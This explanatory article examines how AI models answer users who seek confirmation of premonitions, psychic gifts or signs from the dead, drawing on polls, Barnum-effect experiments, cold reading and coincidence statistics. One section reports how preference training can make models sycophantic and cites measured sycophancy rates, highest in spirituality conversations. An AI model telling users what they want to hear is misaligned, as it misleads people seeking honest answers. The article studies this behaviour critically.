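# How language models should respond when users seek validation for paranormal experiences

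## What is a user asking for when they bring a paranormal experience to an assistant?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly for work and for looking things up, but some also tell them about premonitions, symbolic dreams, signs from dead relatives and beliefs about their own psychic powers. An *unusual experience* is the event as the person lived it, such as a sensed presence or a striking coincidence, whatever its cause. A *paranormal explanation* attributes that experience to precognition (knowing the future by no ordinary means), telepathy, spirits or another cause that science does not recognise. These users often hope to hear that the experience was real, which can mean either that they had the experience or that the paranormal explanation is correct.

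A user who seeks validation for a paranormal experience may want the assistant to confirm that their feeling is reasonable, that they had the experience, or that their explanation is true. For example, a user might write, "Last night I dreamed about a car crash. This morning my cousin was in one. Was it real?" The user could be asking whether it was reasonable to be so frightened, whether they really had the experience, or whether the dream foretold the accident. An assistant can say yes to any of these without saying yes to the others.

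An assistant needs very little evidence to validate a user's feelings. Someone who has a nightmare about a crash and hears of a cousin's accident a few hours later has good reason to be shaken, whatever caused the dream. The assistant has only the user's word that the dream happened, but it has no more reason to doubt a dream than a headache. However, "I dreamed about this crash" is a larger claim than "I dreamed about a crash", because it includes a match between the dream and the event that somebody would have to check. The user's explanation is a claim about how the world works. If the dream foretold the accident, something about the accident reached the user before it happened, and the user's sincerity can't establish whether it did.

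Replying "Yes, it was real" or a flat "no" gives the same answer to everything the user is asking. After a "no", the user may well think the assistant has called them a liar. Softer phrases such as "I believe you" or "trust what you felt" have the same fault, because a user who hopes they had a premonition can easily take them as agreement that they did.

An explanation can also fail to address what a person is feeling. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a family in Chennai, India, whose 27-year-old relative died in a car crash in Alaska. A guru told the woman's mother that the death was the work of karma and that she should use the opportunity to connect with her inner nature. This explanation came from the family's own tradition, but it did not help. The aunt, Kripa Vaidyanathan, did not object to karma as a doctrine, but she called the reply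 cruel to someone who had just lost a child. The family turned to chatbots, which she found easier "because ChatGPT is not judging you".

### The usual requests

Some users want a dream interpreted and ask questions such as "Why do I keep dreaming that my teeth fall out?" The user mentions no event that the dream might have predicted, so the assistant can *answer within a practice*, which means explaining what a card, star sign or dream symbol means to people who use it, without asserting that the practice works.

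A request for a tarot or star-chart reading looks like a request for a definition, but the user also expects the assistant to apply the cards or chart to their own life. The assistant can easily go from explaining that a card stands for endings to telling the user that their relationship is ending. In *Practically Magic*, Hong tried ChatGPT on astrology, tarot and dream interpretation after posts offering prompts for on-demand readings began appearing in her TikTok feed, and she published reviews along with her prompts.

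The car-crash message is a request to confirm a premonition after the event. A request is harder to answer when the event is still ahead and the user has a decision to make, as in "I dreamed my flight went down. Should I still go?" A reply that endorses the dream as a premonition could lead the user to cancel the trip or to board the plane terrified.

Some users ask about signs from the dead: "A robin sat on the fence all through the morning of Dad's funeral. Was that him?" Grief probably matters more here than an explanation of the robin, so a reply can say a good deal about the father and the comfort the bird gave before it discusses whether the robin was him. It should still address that question, because the user asked it.

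Finally, some users want an assistant to endorse an ability, as in "I always know who's calling before I look. Am I psychic?" Agreeing that a person is psychic goes further than agreeing that one dream came true, because it lends weight to every hunch they have afterwards. Manchester Times' *One in five Americans think they have psychic abilities* reports a survey of 2,000 adults in which 19% thought they were basically psychic. The poll is loose and mainly about intuition. Respondents felt their intuition most strongly when, for example, something was "off" (33%) or someone was being dishonest (28%), so some of the 19% may mean only that they read people well.

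Any of these messages may occasionally come from someone who is developing a psychosis, and the wording alone will not always give that away.

### How common the beliefs and experiences are

Most of the polling comes from the United States, where believers are a large minority on nearly every item. *Paranormal Phenomena Met With Skepticism in U.S.*, by Yi and Hogenboom-Jones, reports a May 2025 Gallup poll in which 48% of adults believed in psychic or spiritual healing and 39% in ghosts. Between 24% and 29% believed in each of telepathy, communication with the dead, clairvoyance, astrology, reincarnation and witches. Most of these figures have barely changed since 2001, though belief in telepathy fell by seven points and belief in clairvoyance and in psychic healing by six each. The beliefs also cluster, with 34% of adults accepting at least three of the eight, and five on average, while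 the rest averaged one. A user who believes in messages from the dead is therefore likely to believe in several of the others too.

Many people are undecided about the paranormal. Roughly one in five told Gallup they were unsure about any given item in its poll. When YouGov asked 8,276 adults about ghosts in June 2026, 21% said they definitely believed, 23% said they probably did, and 14% were not sure, according to Voronoi's *Belief in Ghosts* (2026). So a user who asks "was it real?" may not have made up their mind, and the reply may influence what they decide.

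Polls about experiences give higher numbers. *Survey Explores Americans' Paranormal Experiences & Beliefs* (Binnall, 2025) reports that YouGov asked 1,136 US citizens about 13 kinds of experience in October 2025, and 60% had had at least one, down from 67% two years earlier. The most common were feeling a presence or unknown energy (35%) and smelling an unexplained odour (32%). Many people have smelled something they couldn't identify without attributing it to a spirit, so the 60% doesn't measure how many people hold a paranormal explanation.

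People seem quite able to distinguish an experience from its explanation. In *Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens*, Brenan (2026) reports that 17% of Americans say they have seen a UFO, yet Americans are more likely to attribute such sightings to human activity or natural phenomena than to aliens.

Pew Research Center's *30% of Americans Consult Astrology, Tarot Cards or Fortune Tellers* (2025) reports that 30% of US adults surveyed in October 2024 did so at least once a year. Astrology was the most common (28%), followed by tarot (11%) and fortune tellers (6%). Twice as many adults did these things mostly for fun (20%) as mostly for helpful insights (10%). Only 1% relied on them a lot for major life decisions, and another 5% relied on them a little. On these figures, an assistant that answered every horoscope request with a lecture on evidence would misjudge most of the people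 who ask.

### How many people ask an AI

No national survey seems to have asked people whether they consult chatbots about premonitions, spirits or the future. A Fortune headline from October 2026, "1 in 10 Americans are reviving the pagan practice of prophecy", suggests otherwise, but the essay below it cites Pew for the 10% and describes it as the share of Americans who use chatbots for emotional support or companionship. *The GPT Oracle* (2026), as the essay is called, is by the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari. It compares chatbots with ancient oracles and argues that people grant both authority partly because nobody can see how they produce their answers.

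*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. About half (49%) said they used chatbots. Pew asked those users, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", and a fifth of them, or 10% of all adults, said yes to "For emotional support or advice". Companionship was a separate item, to which 4% of adults said yes. The other items were medical advice, diet and fitness, searching for information, work, images and video, news, and fun. No item covered prophecy, divination or religion. The 10% includes anyone who once asked ChatGPT how to cope with a rude manager, but might not include someone who asks it for a weekly tarot reading purely for amusement.

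The closest thing to a direct measure is *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. This group made up 27% of the internet users screened, and 26% of the group had used AI to help them explore "spiritual, religious, philosophical beliefs". That is about 7% of internet-using adults, though the true share must be somewhat higher because people outside the group were not asked. But the item is very broad, covering a student reading about the Stoics as well as a widow asking about a flickering lamp.

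People do ask assistants for readings. Tarot and astrology appear in *Harvard Business Review*'s 2026 list of what people do with generative AI, according to QOSHE's *Turning to AI for Meaning and Transcendence* (2026), and researchers in China have studied people who use models for divination. The *Harvard Business Review* list can't be used to estimate how many people do this. Its compilers drew nearly 13,000 cases from posts and conversations on Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, according to Neodata Group's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026). People who post about their tarot prompts are not a representative sample of users.

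Surveys of how much people trust AI are a poor substitute for surveys of how they use it. In November 2025, *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, from Barna, a firm that researches American Christianity, reported that 30% of adults rated spiritual advice from AI as at least as trustworthy as a pastor's. Yet asking about faith ranked near the bottom of practising Christians' uses of AI in Barna's research. In a 2025 Pew survey, 73% of Americans wanted AI to play no part in advising people about their faith in God, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025).

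In 2026 YouGov found that 13% of Americans, and 23% of those under 30, had told a chatbot a problem or secret that they had told no one else. If some of those secrets involve premonitions or hearing voices, the assistant's reply is the only one those users have had, so it might matter more.

### What is doing the answering

An assistant runs on a *language model*, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. It builds a reply piece by piece by predicting what would plausibly come next. Its only information about the car-crash dream is what the user typed and what it absorbed from other people's writing about dreams. That writing includes psychology textbooks, dream dictionaries, ghost stories and the websites of working psychics, and the model's reply can resemble any of these.

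The kind of reply a model gives depends a good deal on preference training, a later stage of training in which developers adjust the model to produce replies that people, or models of people's judgements, rate highly. In a simple version, the model writes two replies to the same message, a rater marks the better one, and the developers adjust the model towards replies like it. They repeat this many thousands of times. Suppose one reply to a user's crash dream is sympathetic but says such dreams are common, and the other says the user may have a gift. If raters tend to prefer the second, the model will learn to tell users they may have a gift.

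The result is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The same kind of training can also discourage sycophancy if the rater rewards something else. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, invented scenarios about relationship trouble and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded the responses against the company's written account of how the model should behave.

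Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, the highest rate of any subject. Anthropic worked on relationship guidance first because it accounted for more sycophantic conversations in total. The company reported that its next models did better on relationships and on guidance as a whole, but gave no separate result for spirituality.

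The 38% is the closest available figure for the requests described here, but it is rough. "Spirituality" covers prayer and doubt as well as ghosts, and the grader was a Claude model whose verdicts Anthropic checked by hand only in small part. The grader's criteria also don't distinguish between kinds of validation. Telling the grieving user how much the robin must have meant that morning validates a feeling and isn't sycophantic, whereas telling them the robin was their father because they plainly want it to have been is. We can't tell from the published rate how many of the 38% were of the sycophantic kind.

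## Why do vague readings feel personally accurate?

People who believe in a psychic or a horoscope often say they believe because the reading described them exactly. They may well be right that it did, but an accurate description is evidence of a psychic gift only if it would have been wrong about most other people, and many readings consist of sentences that would fit almost anyone. Psychologists call these sentences *Barnum statements*. They are vague and usually flattering, and they fit most people, but each person takes them as specific to themselves. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) traces the name to the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who believed in offering a little something for everybody.

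### Forer's classroom experiment

The best-known demonstration came from Bertram Forer, a psychologist at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles. He was worried that psychologists sometimes checked a personality test by asking clients whether the results sounded right. Forer thought this proved very little, because clients will agree with anything that is true of everybody. A handwriting reader in a night club had defended his readings to Forer in the same way, saying that his clients confirmed them. Forer replied that a psychologist could get just as much agreement blindfolded.

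In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes an experiment on his introductory psychology class. After he told the students about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and secret ambitions, they asked to take it, and 39 did. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book, and they included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "You have a great deal of unused capacity". The students were seated apart, so nobody saw a neighbour's sketch.

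The students rated, from 0 to 5, first how well the test revealed personality and then how well the sketch captured their own basic characteristics. They also marked each statement in the sketch true, false or uncertain. The test averaged 4.31 and the sketch 4.26. Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, and only five gave it less than 4. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every student raised a hand and the class burst out laughing.

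The students accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements, but they accepted some far more often than others. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, and all but one agreed that they sometimes doubted their decisions. Only 18 agreed that their sexual adjustment had presented problems, and only 12 that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Rejecting statements did little to lower students' ratings of the test. One student accepted just five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Across the class, students who accepted more statements rated the sketch higher, but they didn't rate the test significantly higher. Forer concluded that once a sketch fits well enough, people approve of the method that supposedly produced it.

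Because every student got the same text, the high ratings can't reflect anything the questionnaire detected about individuals. The seating also stopped students from comparing sketches. But Forer had no comparison group. He gave nobody a sketch based on their real answers, and he told nobody that the sketch described people in general. We can't tell from his figures how much the ratings depended on the students' names on the page, their trust in a teacher, or the truth of the statements. The students had also asked for the evaluations, and their ratings weren't anonymous, so politeness may have raised them.

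Dickson and Kelly point out that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements do fit them and they have nothing to compare them with. Forer was therefore a little unfair to his students when he called his experiment a demonstration of gullibility. A student can be right to agree that she is sometimes self-critical but wrong to conclude from this that the test must work.

Three weeks later, when the students knew about the trick, Forer asked the 32 who were present to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Eight remembered giving the sketch a lower rating than they really had, and none remembered a higher one. Forer thought these students were protecting their self-esteem. Whatever the reason, people's later accounts of how much a reading impressed them aren't very reliable.

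### Does it still work?

Many researchers have repeated the experiment. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (Gonthier and Thomassin, 2025) describes the largest recent version, in which 2,269 psychology undergraduates in five cohorts took a fake online test before their first course on psychological measurement. Of the students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% said they would be willing to use it as psychologists.

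The test was not especially plausible. According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, the students answered 30 ordinary questions, such as whether talking to other people gave them energy, and then rated 20 "life dreams" that included winning the lottery and living forever. The instructions described the test as validated and state-of-the-art. Most of the students thought it worked, even though it was worthless. They gave it an average of 3.59 out of 5, lower than the 4.31 that Forer's students gave his. Present-day students may be more sceptical than students were in the 1940s, or an online exercise may be less persuasive than a sheet of paper from your own teacher.

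Adults outside the classroom seem to be even less impressed. Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová (2020), in *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, showed a Barnum profile to 965 adults in two experiments. Their belief in it averaged about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. The score combined several questions about the profile and the method behind it, so the comparison with Forer's class is rough. Still, Forer's 4.3 out of 5 probably overstates how impressed people normally are by a horoscope.

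Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, supplied the comparison groups that Forer lacked. He had 243 university students complete a standard 240-item personality questionnaire. Two or three weeks later, each student received a profile that reported their real results, reversed them, flattered them, or described someone average on every trait. The median accuracy rating was 6 out of 7 for the real, flattering and average profiles. The reversed profile was as wrong as Poškus could make it, and its median rating was 5, so students noticed that it fit less well but still found it fairly accurate.

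Poškus also compared students' ratings of individual statements with their questionnaire scores. Among students who received the flattering profile, those who scored as more sociable or more organised tended to agree more strongly with statements describing them that way. He argues that people accept these descriptions partly for good reasons and partly too readily, and that researchers should separate the two before calling anyone gullible.

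In 1955 the psychologist Norman Sundberg gave 44 students two personality sketches each. Two experienced psychologists had written one from the student's own results on a leading personality test, and the other was fake. Twenty-six students (59%) chose the fake as the better description. Random guessing would produce a similar split, so it is safer to conclude that the students couldn't tell which sketch was theirs than that people prefer a fake to the truth, as sceptics sometimes claim from this result.

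### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The best-supported influence is the belief that a description is personal. Hyman's *Cold Reading* (1977) summarises experiments by C. R. Snyder and his colleagues at the University of Kansas. Students typically rated a sketch between 3 and 4 out of 5 when told it was generally true of people, but about 4.5 when told the same sketch had been written "for you, personally". In a version with a made-up astrologer, students who gave the year and month of their birth rated the sketch higher than those who gave nothing, and those who also gave the day rated it higher still. Dickson and Kelly found that several other studies had repeated the basic result. Two had found no significant difference, though their ratings were still mostly higher when students believed the sketch was personal.

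People seem able to spot a Barnum statement when someone asks whether it describes them uniquely, though they may not think to ask this themselves. In 1977, Roger Greene asked students whether a general sketch was accurate and, separately, whether it described them as a unique person. They said it was accurate but would fit their classmates just as well.

Flattery helps too. In all but one of the studies that Dickson and Kelly reviewed, students accepted favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones. The exception relied on judges' impressions of the students' comments, and two later studies that asked students directly got the usual result. It is harder to say why flattery works, because making a statement less pleasant often makes it true of fewer people. "You are usually honest" is both nicer and more widely true than "You often steal". Too much praise may also look suspicious.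 Hyman and his students at Harvard found that the best mix was about three-quarters desirable statements that sounded specific and one-quarter undesirable statements that sounded general. The undesirable ones apparently made the rest more plausible.

There is only limited evidence that people find a reading more accurate when it comes from an authority. Hyman maintains that people will accept even a poor reading from somebody with prestige. In one of his Harvard experiments, half the students were led to believe that a sketch came from an astrologer, and the other half that it came from a new "Harvard Basic Personality Profile". Both groups agreed equally with the individual statements, but the astrology group rated the whole sketch lower, explaining that such general statements would fit anyone. However, most of the studies reviewed by Dickson and Kelly found no significant difference between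 readings credited to a psychologist, a fellow student or a computer. Status mattered mainly when the reading was unflattering, since people accepted criticism more readily from somebody important.

Later work gives little support to Hyman's Harvard result. Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová told half their participants that a profile came from astrology and the other half that it came from psychological tests. This made no significant difference to how much participants believed the profile in either experiment. Center for Inquiry (1991) notes that the effect appears whether researchers attribute a profile to palmistry, handwriting, tarot cards or a personal interview. The person giving the reading doesn't need a respectable method, as long as the client thinks the reading is about them.

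People who already believed in the paranormal found the profile more accurate, and people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer found it less accurate. Both links were modest. The puzzle result doesn't prove that careful thinking makes such a profile seem less accurate, because the experimenters' attempt to get people to think more carefully didn't work.

### How cold reading works

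Unlike a printed personality sketch, a psychic can respond to the person receiving the reading. *Cold reading* is a set of techniques for seeming to know about a stranger's life by using general statements, guesses and the stranger's own feedback. Ray Hyman, a University of Oregon psychologist who had read palms for money as a teenager, wrote the classic account. His article is a mock instruction manual that grew out of a handout for his students.

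Hyman advises the reader to start by being modest and telling the client that the reading depends as much on the client's cooperation as on the reader's talent. The reader adds that words are imprecise, so the client should interpret what they hear in terms of their own life. Hyman considers this the most important advice. It gives the reader an excuse for every mistake and prompts the client to search their memory for something that fits.

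The reader opens with generalities, which often fit because people mostly visit a reader about love, money or health, and they face many of the same upheavals, such as marriage, children and the death of parents. A reader can also cover both opposites in one sentence. Forer's sketch described the students as sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, which is true of almost everybody.

The reader also looks for clues. Hyman retells a story from the magician John Mulholland about a young woman who visited a character reader in the 1930s. She wore a wedding ring, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind sold to people with foot trouble. The reader guessed that her husband had recently died and left her poor, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He also guessed that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon. He was right, and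 he told her it was fine to marry. People retell stories like this because the guess was correct, so we shouldn't take it as typical of a reader's success.

Most readers need to make many guesses and watch how the client reacts. In a method Hyman calls "fishing," the reader phrases a guess as a question, then turns it into an assertion if the client responds well. Clients often answer and then add more. Later the reader repeats the information in different words, and the client forgets having supplied it. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did about three-quarters of the talking but afterwards insisted that she hadn't said a word.

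The invented reading below shows how these factors work together. The client is a woman in her fifties who hopes to hear from her late father but hasn't told the medium whom she wants to reach.

1. **"I don't always get the exact words, so tell me if something means more to you than it does to me."** The medium has asked for help before claiming anything. From now on, if a statement doesn't fit, the wording is at fault.
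2. **"You're the strong one in your family, though there are days when you'd love somebody to look after you."** This is a compliment that covers both opposites. Whether she feels strong or exhausted this week, half the sentence describes her.
3. **"I have an older man here, like a father, and I'm feeling something in the chest."** Most women of her age have lost a father, a grandfather or an uncle. "Something in the chest" could be a heart attack, lung cancer, pneumonia or a bad cough. She starts to cry, and the medium can be fairly sure that the man is her father.
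4. **"It's your dad. Is there a J or a G around him, a John or a George?"** The word "around" lets the name belong to his brother, his best friend or his doctor. The two letters also cover a great many men's names. She shakes her head.
5. **"Keep hold of that one, because someone in the family will know who it is."** The medium has turned a miss into a hit that hasn't happened yet. If her aunt remembers a neighbour called Geoff, she will be amazed. If nobody remembers anyone, she will probably forget about it.
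6. **"He's showing me something he always had with him, something he'd hold in his hand."** A pen, a watch, a set of keys or a walking stick would all do. She says it must be his pipe.
7. **"Yes, he's laughing about that pipe, and he's glad you kept it."** The medium repeats what she has just said and adds one more guess, that somebody kept the pipe.

After a reading, a woman might tell her sister that the medium knew about their father's heart attack and described his pipe. But the medium said only "something in the chest", which the woman interpreted as the heart attack, and mentioned a pipe only after she did. She isn't lying or being stupid. Hyman argues that she used the same skills people need to understand any conversation, because speakers always leave gaps and listeners fill them from what they know.

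Hyman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people found meaning in random answers. Subjects explained a personal problem to a "counsellor" in the next room and asked him yes-or-no questions. He took his answers from a table of random numbers, but the typical subject was sure that the counsellor had understood the problem and was giving good advice.

Hyman's account of cold reading rests mostly on his own experience and on anecdotes. The laboratory studies mainly tested fixed sketches, and in 1985 Dickson and Kelly still listed the reader's use of a client's reactions as a subject for future research. The individual techniques are believable and easy to observe, but this literature gives no figure for how often a live cold reading succeeds.

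### Readers who believe in their own gift

A person can give cold readings without knowing it. When Hyman began reading palms, he didn't believe in palmistry, but he acted as though he did because clients expected it. They kept telling him how accurate he was, and after a few years he became a firm believer. Then Stanley Jaks, a professional mentalist he respected, suggested telling clients the opposite of what the lines on their hands indicated. To Hyman's "surprise and horror", these readings were just as successful.

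Satisfied clients can convince a psychic reader that the gift is real as easily as the reader convinces them. The NESS (2008), a sceptics' website, similarly describes people who notice small clues without realising it and mistake the result for psychic intuition. Someone who asks an assistant "Am I psychic?" may have had years of sincere confirmation from friends without anyone having cheated. Hyman's reversed palm readings are a good model for testing such a gift because they could have shown that his method was wrong.

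### The arithmetic of vague and specific statements

Suppose a reader makes ten statements, each of which is true of 90% of people. On average, a client will find nine of them correct, even if the reader has never met the client and is reading from a card. If the statements are independent, about 93% of clients will find at least eight correct, and 35% will find all ten correct.

Forer's students accepted an average of 10.2 of his 13 statements, or 78%, so a reader who recited his list to a similar class could expect about ten hits with each student. The true rate may be a little lower, because people agree more readily with a statement when they think it is a finding about them. Poškus cites earlier research that found this by presenting statements either as feedback or as questionnaire items.

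The 90% is a *base rate*, which is how common something is before we consider any particular evidence. To judge how much a hit supports the claim that the reader has a psychic gift, we also need the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference. Even if we assume a gifted reader is always right, a guesser is right with probability 0.9, so the ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1.

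If the reader makes a correct statement that is true of only 2% of people, such as "You broke your left arm falling off a horse", the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. The table compares this with other results, again on the assumption that the statements are independent.

| What the reader gets right | Chance for a reader who is never wrong | Chance for a guesser | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement true of 90% of people | 1 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
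| Ten out of ten such statements | 1 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| One statement true of 2% of people | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| At least one of fifty different statements, each true of 2% of people | 1 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

One specific hit is therefore much stronger evidence than ten vague ones, even if we expect less of a gifted reader. If such a reader would get the riding accident right only half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25, still far more than 2.9. If a gifted reader recited the same ten vague statements to everybody, they would also score about nine, and the ratio would be exactly 1.

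Even a ratio of 50 doesn't prove that the reader is psychic. Someone who started out thinking the chance was one in a million should now put it at about one in 20,000. The ratio is also only that high if a reader without psychic ability would be guessing blindly. If the client has a horse on her key ring or has posted about the accident online, such a reader has a much better than 2% chance of being right.

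We can't always tell how many people a statement fits from how specific it sounds. "You have a scar on your left knee" sounds specific, but it may fit many people, since children often fall over. We can find out by asking people. For *A Newspaper Survey*, Blackmore (1997) put ten statements of this kind to readers of the *Daily Telegraph* and received 6,238 replies.

The bottom row of the table matters most for a live reading. A reader who tries fifty different long shots has a 64% chance of at least one success, but that success is almost no evidence once we count the other attempts. To judge whether a psychic really knew about her riding accident, a client would need to remember how many other things the psychic tried first, but Hyman's tea-leaf client couldn't even remember that she had spoken.

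## Why do dreams and coincidences feel like premonitions, and does any precognition survive testing?

Dreamers make many attempts at a match, just as psychics make many guesses for a client. People dream every night, and hardly anyone counts the dreams that nothing follows. But a person who dreams about a car crash and hears about a real one the next morning supplies both the dream and the match, so there is no psychic to suspect.

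James Alcock, a Canadian psychologist, has long criticised parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. He argues that the way human minds handle information will sometimes give all of us experiences that seem paranormal, even if nothing paranormal exists. If he is right, we can't tell from the experience alone whether precognition is real. Researchers have to test for it under conditions that rule out ordinary explanations, and they have been doing so for more than a century.

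### Apophenia

*Apophenia* is seeing a meaningful pattern in unrelated events. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad introduced the idea in a 1958 book on how schizophrenia begins. The illness can bring hallucinations and *delusions* (false beliefs held firmly despite contrary evidence and not shared by the person's culture or religion). Conrad's patients often began with a tense feeling that something was about to happen, which he named after an actors' word for stage fright. Then ordinary things, such as a stranger's cough or a parked car, began to seem meaningful and aimed at them. According to *A Possible Link between Anxiety and Schizophrenia*, Conrad thought the patients' perception had changed, and that their delusions might be attempts to make sense of a world they no longer understood.

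Psychologists now use the word "apophenia" much more widely. *The neuromodulator of exploration*, a paper on dopamine and personality, treats it as a trait that varies across the general population. It tends to be stronger in people who score high on openness, a personality trait that includes imagination and an interest in art. These people also tend to be good at noticing which things really go together, so apophenia may partly be a side effect of a useful skill.

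In *Apophenia as the Disposition to False Positives* (2020), Scott Blain and colleagues tested whether some people are generally prone to detecting things that aren't there. They counted false positives on several computer tasks, such as recognising emotions in faces or hearing a signal in noise, in samples of about 1,200 and 200 people. People who made more of these errors tended to be more open and to report more mild, psychosis-like experiences. Because those experiences include much besides magical thinking, the result is only indirect evidence about belief in the paranormal.

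### Do believers see more patterns?

More direct evidence comes from experiments with coins and paintings. In *Connecting the dots*, van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) showed 264 Americans the results of 100 random coin tosses in ten strings of ten. Participants rated each string, and then the whole series, from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined). They also completed a 30-item scale of supernatural belief, with statements about mind-reading, horoscopes and lucky numbers. People who saw more order in the tosses tended to hold stronger supernatural beliefs. The correlation was 0.38, which means that either measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other.

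The first string in the experiment was HTHHHHHHTH, which happened to read the same backwards, though the researchers hadn't planned it. Any ten tosses have a 1 in 32 chance of reading the same backwards, so in ten strings there is roughly a 27% chance of at least one that does. A participant who thought the string looked arranged was understandably mistaken.

The correlation doesn't show that seeing patterns makes people believe. In a second experiment, with 223 people, van Prooijen and colleagues told half the participants to search the strings for patterns and reminded the other half that the tosses were random. The searchers saw more pattern, averaging 4.0 out of 7 against 3.3, but were no more inclined to believe in the supernatural. In the last of the five experiments, changing people's belief in a particular conspiracy theory affected how much pattern they saw in world events. Belief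 may therefore encourage people to see patterns as much as the reverse.

A third experiment, with 214 people, tested whether the link between seeing patterns and supernatural belief arose because some participants tick high numbers on everything. Half looked for patterns in Jackson Pollock's dripped and flung paintings, and half in Victor Vasarely's geometric designs. People who saw more patterns in the Pollocks tended to have stronger supernatural beliefs (a correlation of 0.32), but those who saw more in the Vasarelys tended to have weaker ones (−0.31). Ticking high numbers on everything would have produced a positive correlation for both painters.

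Later work supports the link but suggests it is modest. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, tested 723 people on a task that separates seeing things that aren't there from missing things that are. Believers in the paranormal gave more false alarms and were worse at telling patterns from noise. But other differences between people and conditions mattered more than belief. Someone who reports a premonition may be a little more likely than average to see faces in static, but we can't infer that they misjudged a particular coincidence.

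### Does losing control make people see patterns?

In 2008 Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky published six experiments in the journal *Science* suggesting that people see more false patterns when they feel they lack control. In some experiments, participants received random feedback on a puzzle, so they could not improve their score. In others, they recalled a time when they had no control. Afterwards they were more likely to see images in visual static, suspect conspiracies and accept superstitions. The idea is appealing because many people report signs and premonitions during bereavement or illness, when they have little control.

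Other researchers have struggled to reproduce such effects. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* reports seven experiments by van Elk and Lodder on magical thinking, paranormal belief, conspiracy belief and the tendency to detect someone's intention behind events. They found no sign of the predicted effects. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found only a small and non-significant effect of threatened control on conspiracy belief. Most of the failed attempts used a different method or outcome from the originals, so they don't show that Whitson and Galinsky's results were flukes. Still, nobody should tell a grieving person as fact that they saw a sign because they felt helpless.

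### Why people remember the dreams that came true

Most dreams don't indicate when an event will happen. A forecast of rain on Saturday is clearly wrong if Saturday is dry, but a dream about a car crash isn't tied to a date, so the dreamer never notices that it has failed. If a crash does happen, the news reminds the dreamer of the dream.

Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich tested this in *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information* (1993) by asking people to read the diary of a student who wondered whether dreams predict the future. The diary recorded her dreams and the events of her life, and only some of the dreams matched a later event. Readers remembered more of the dreams that came true than of those that didn't. This difference depended on the dreams having no set time to come true. When people expect an event at a particular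 time, they remember failures about as well as successes.

Caroline Watt and colleagues found the same bias with an invented dream diary in *Psychological Factors in Precognitive Dream Experiences* (2014). In a second study, they paired dreams with news stories at random and asked volunteers to look for connections. Volunteers who believed more strongly in precognitive dreams tended to find more of them. Both experiments used other people's dreams, which participants have less reason to care about than their own. The bias could well be stronger in real life, where people forget most of their dreams soon after waking unless something reminds them.

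Memory can also make a dream seem closer to the event than it was. Chris French, a psychologist who studies seemingly paranormal experiences, lists false memories and unreliable testimony among their usual explanations in Roe, French and Taylor (2024), *Will the debate about 'psi' ever be settled?* After hearing about her cousin's accident, a woman who dreamed of a red car leaving the road may remember the car as her cousin's. She would be sincere, and unless she had written the dream down before she heard the news, nobody, including her, could tell that her memory had changed.

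### How many dreams should come true by chance?

In his book *Innumeracy* (1988), the mathematician John Allen Paulos assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that a night's dream closely matches some later event. The chance of no match is then 0.9999 on any one night and 0.9999 to the power of 365, or about 0.964, over a year. That leaves about a 3.6% chance of at least one match. In a town of 100,000, some 3,600 people would therefore have a dream that seems to come true within a year, without any precognition.

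Nobody knows the real chance, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that one night's dream matches | People with a match within a year | People with a match within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.6% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 51.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36% | 7.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.036% | 0.7% |

Even in the bottom row, 36 people in the town would have a match every year, and each would have a remarkable story to tell.

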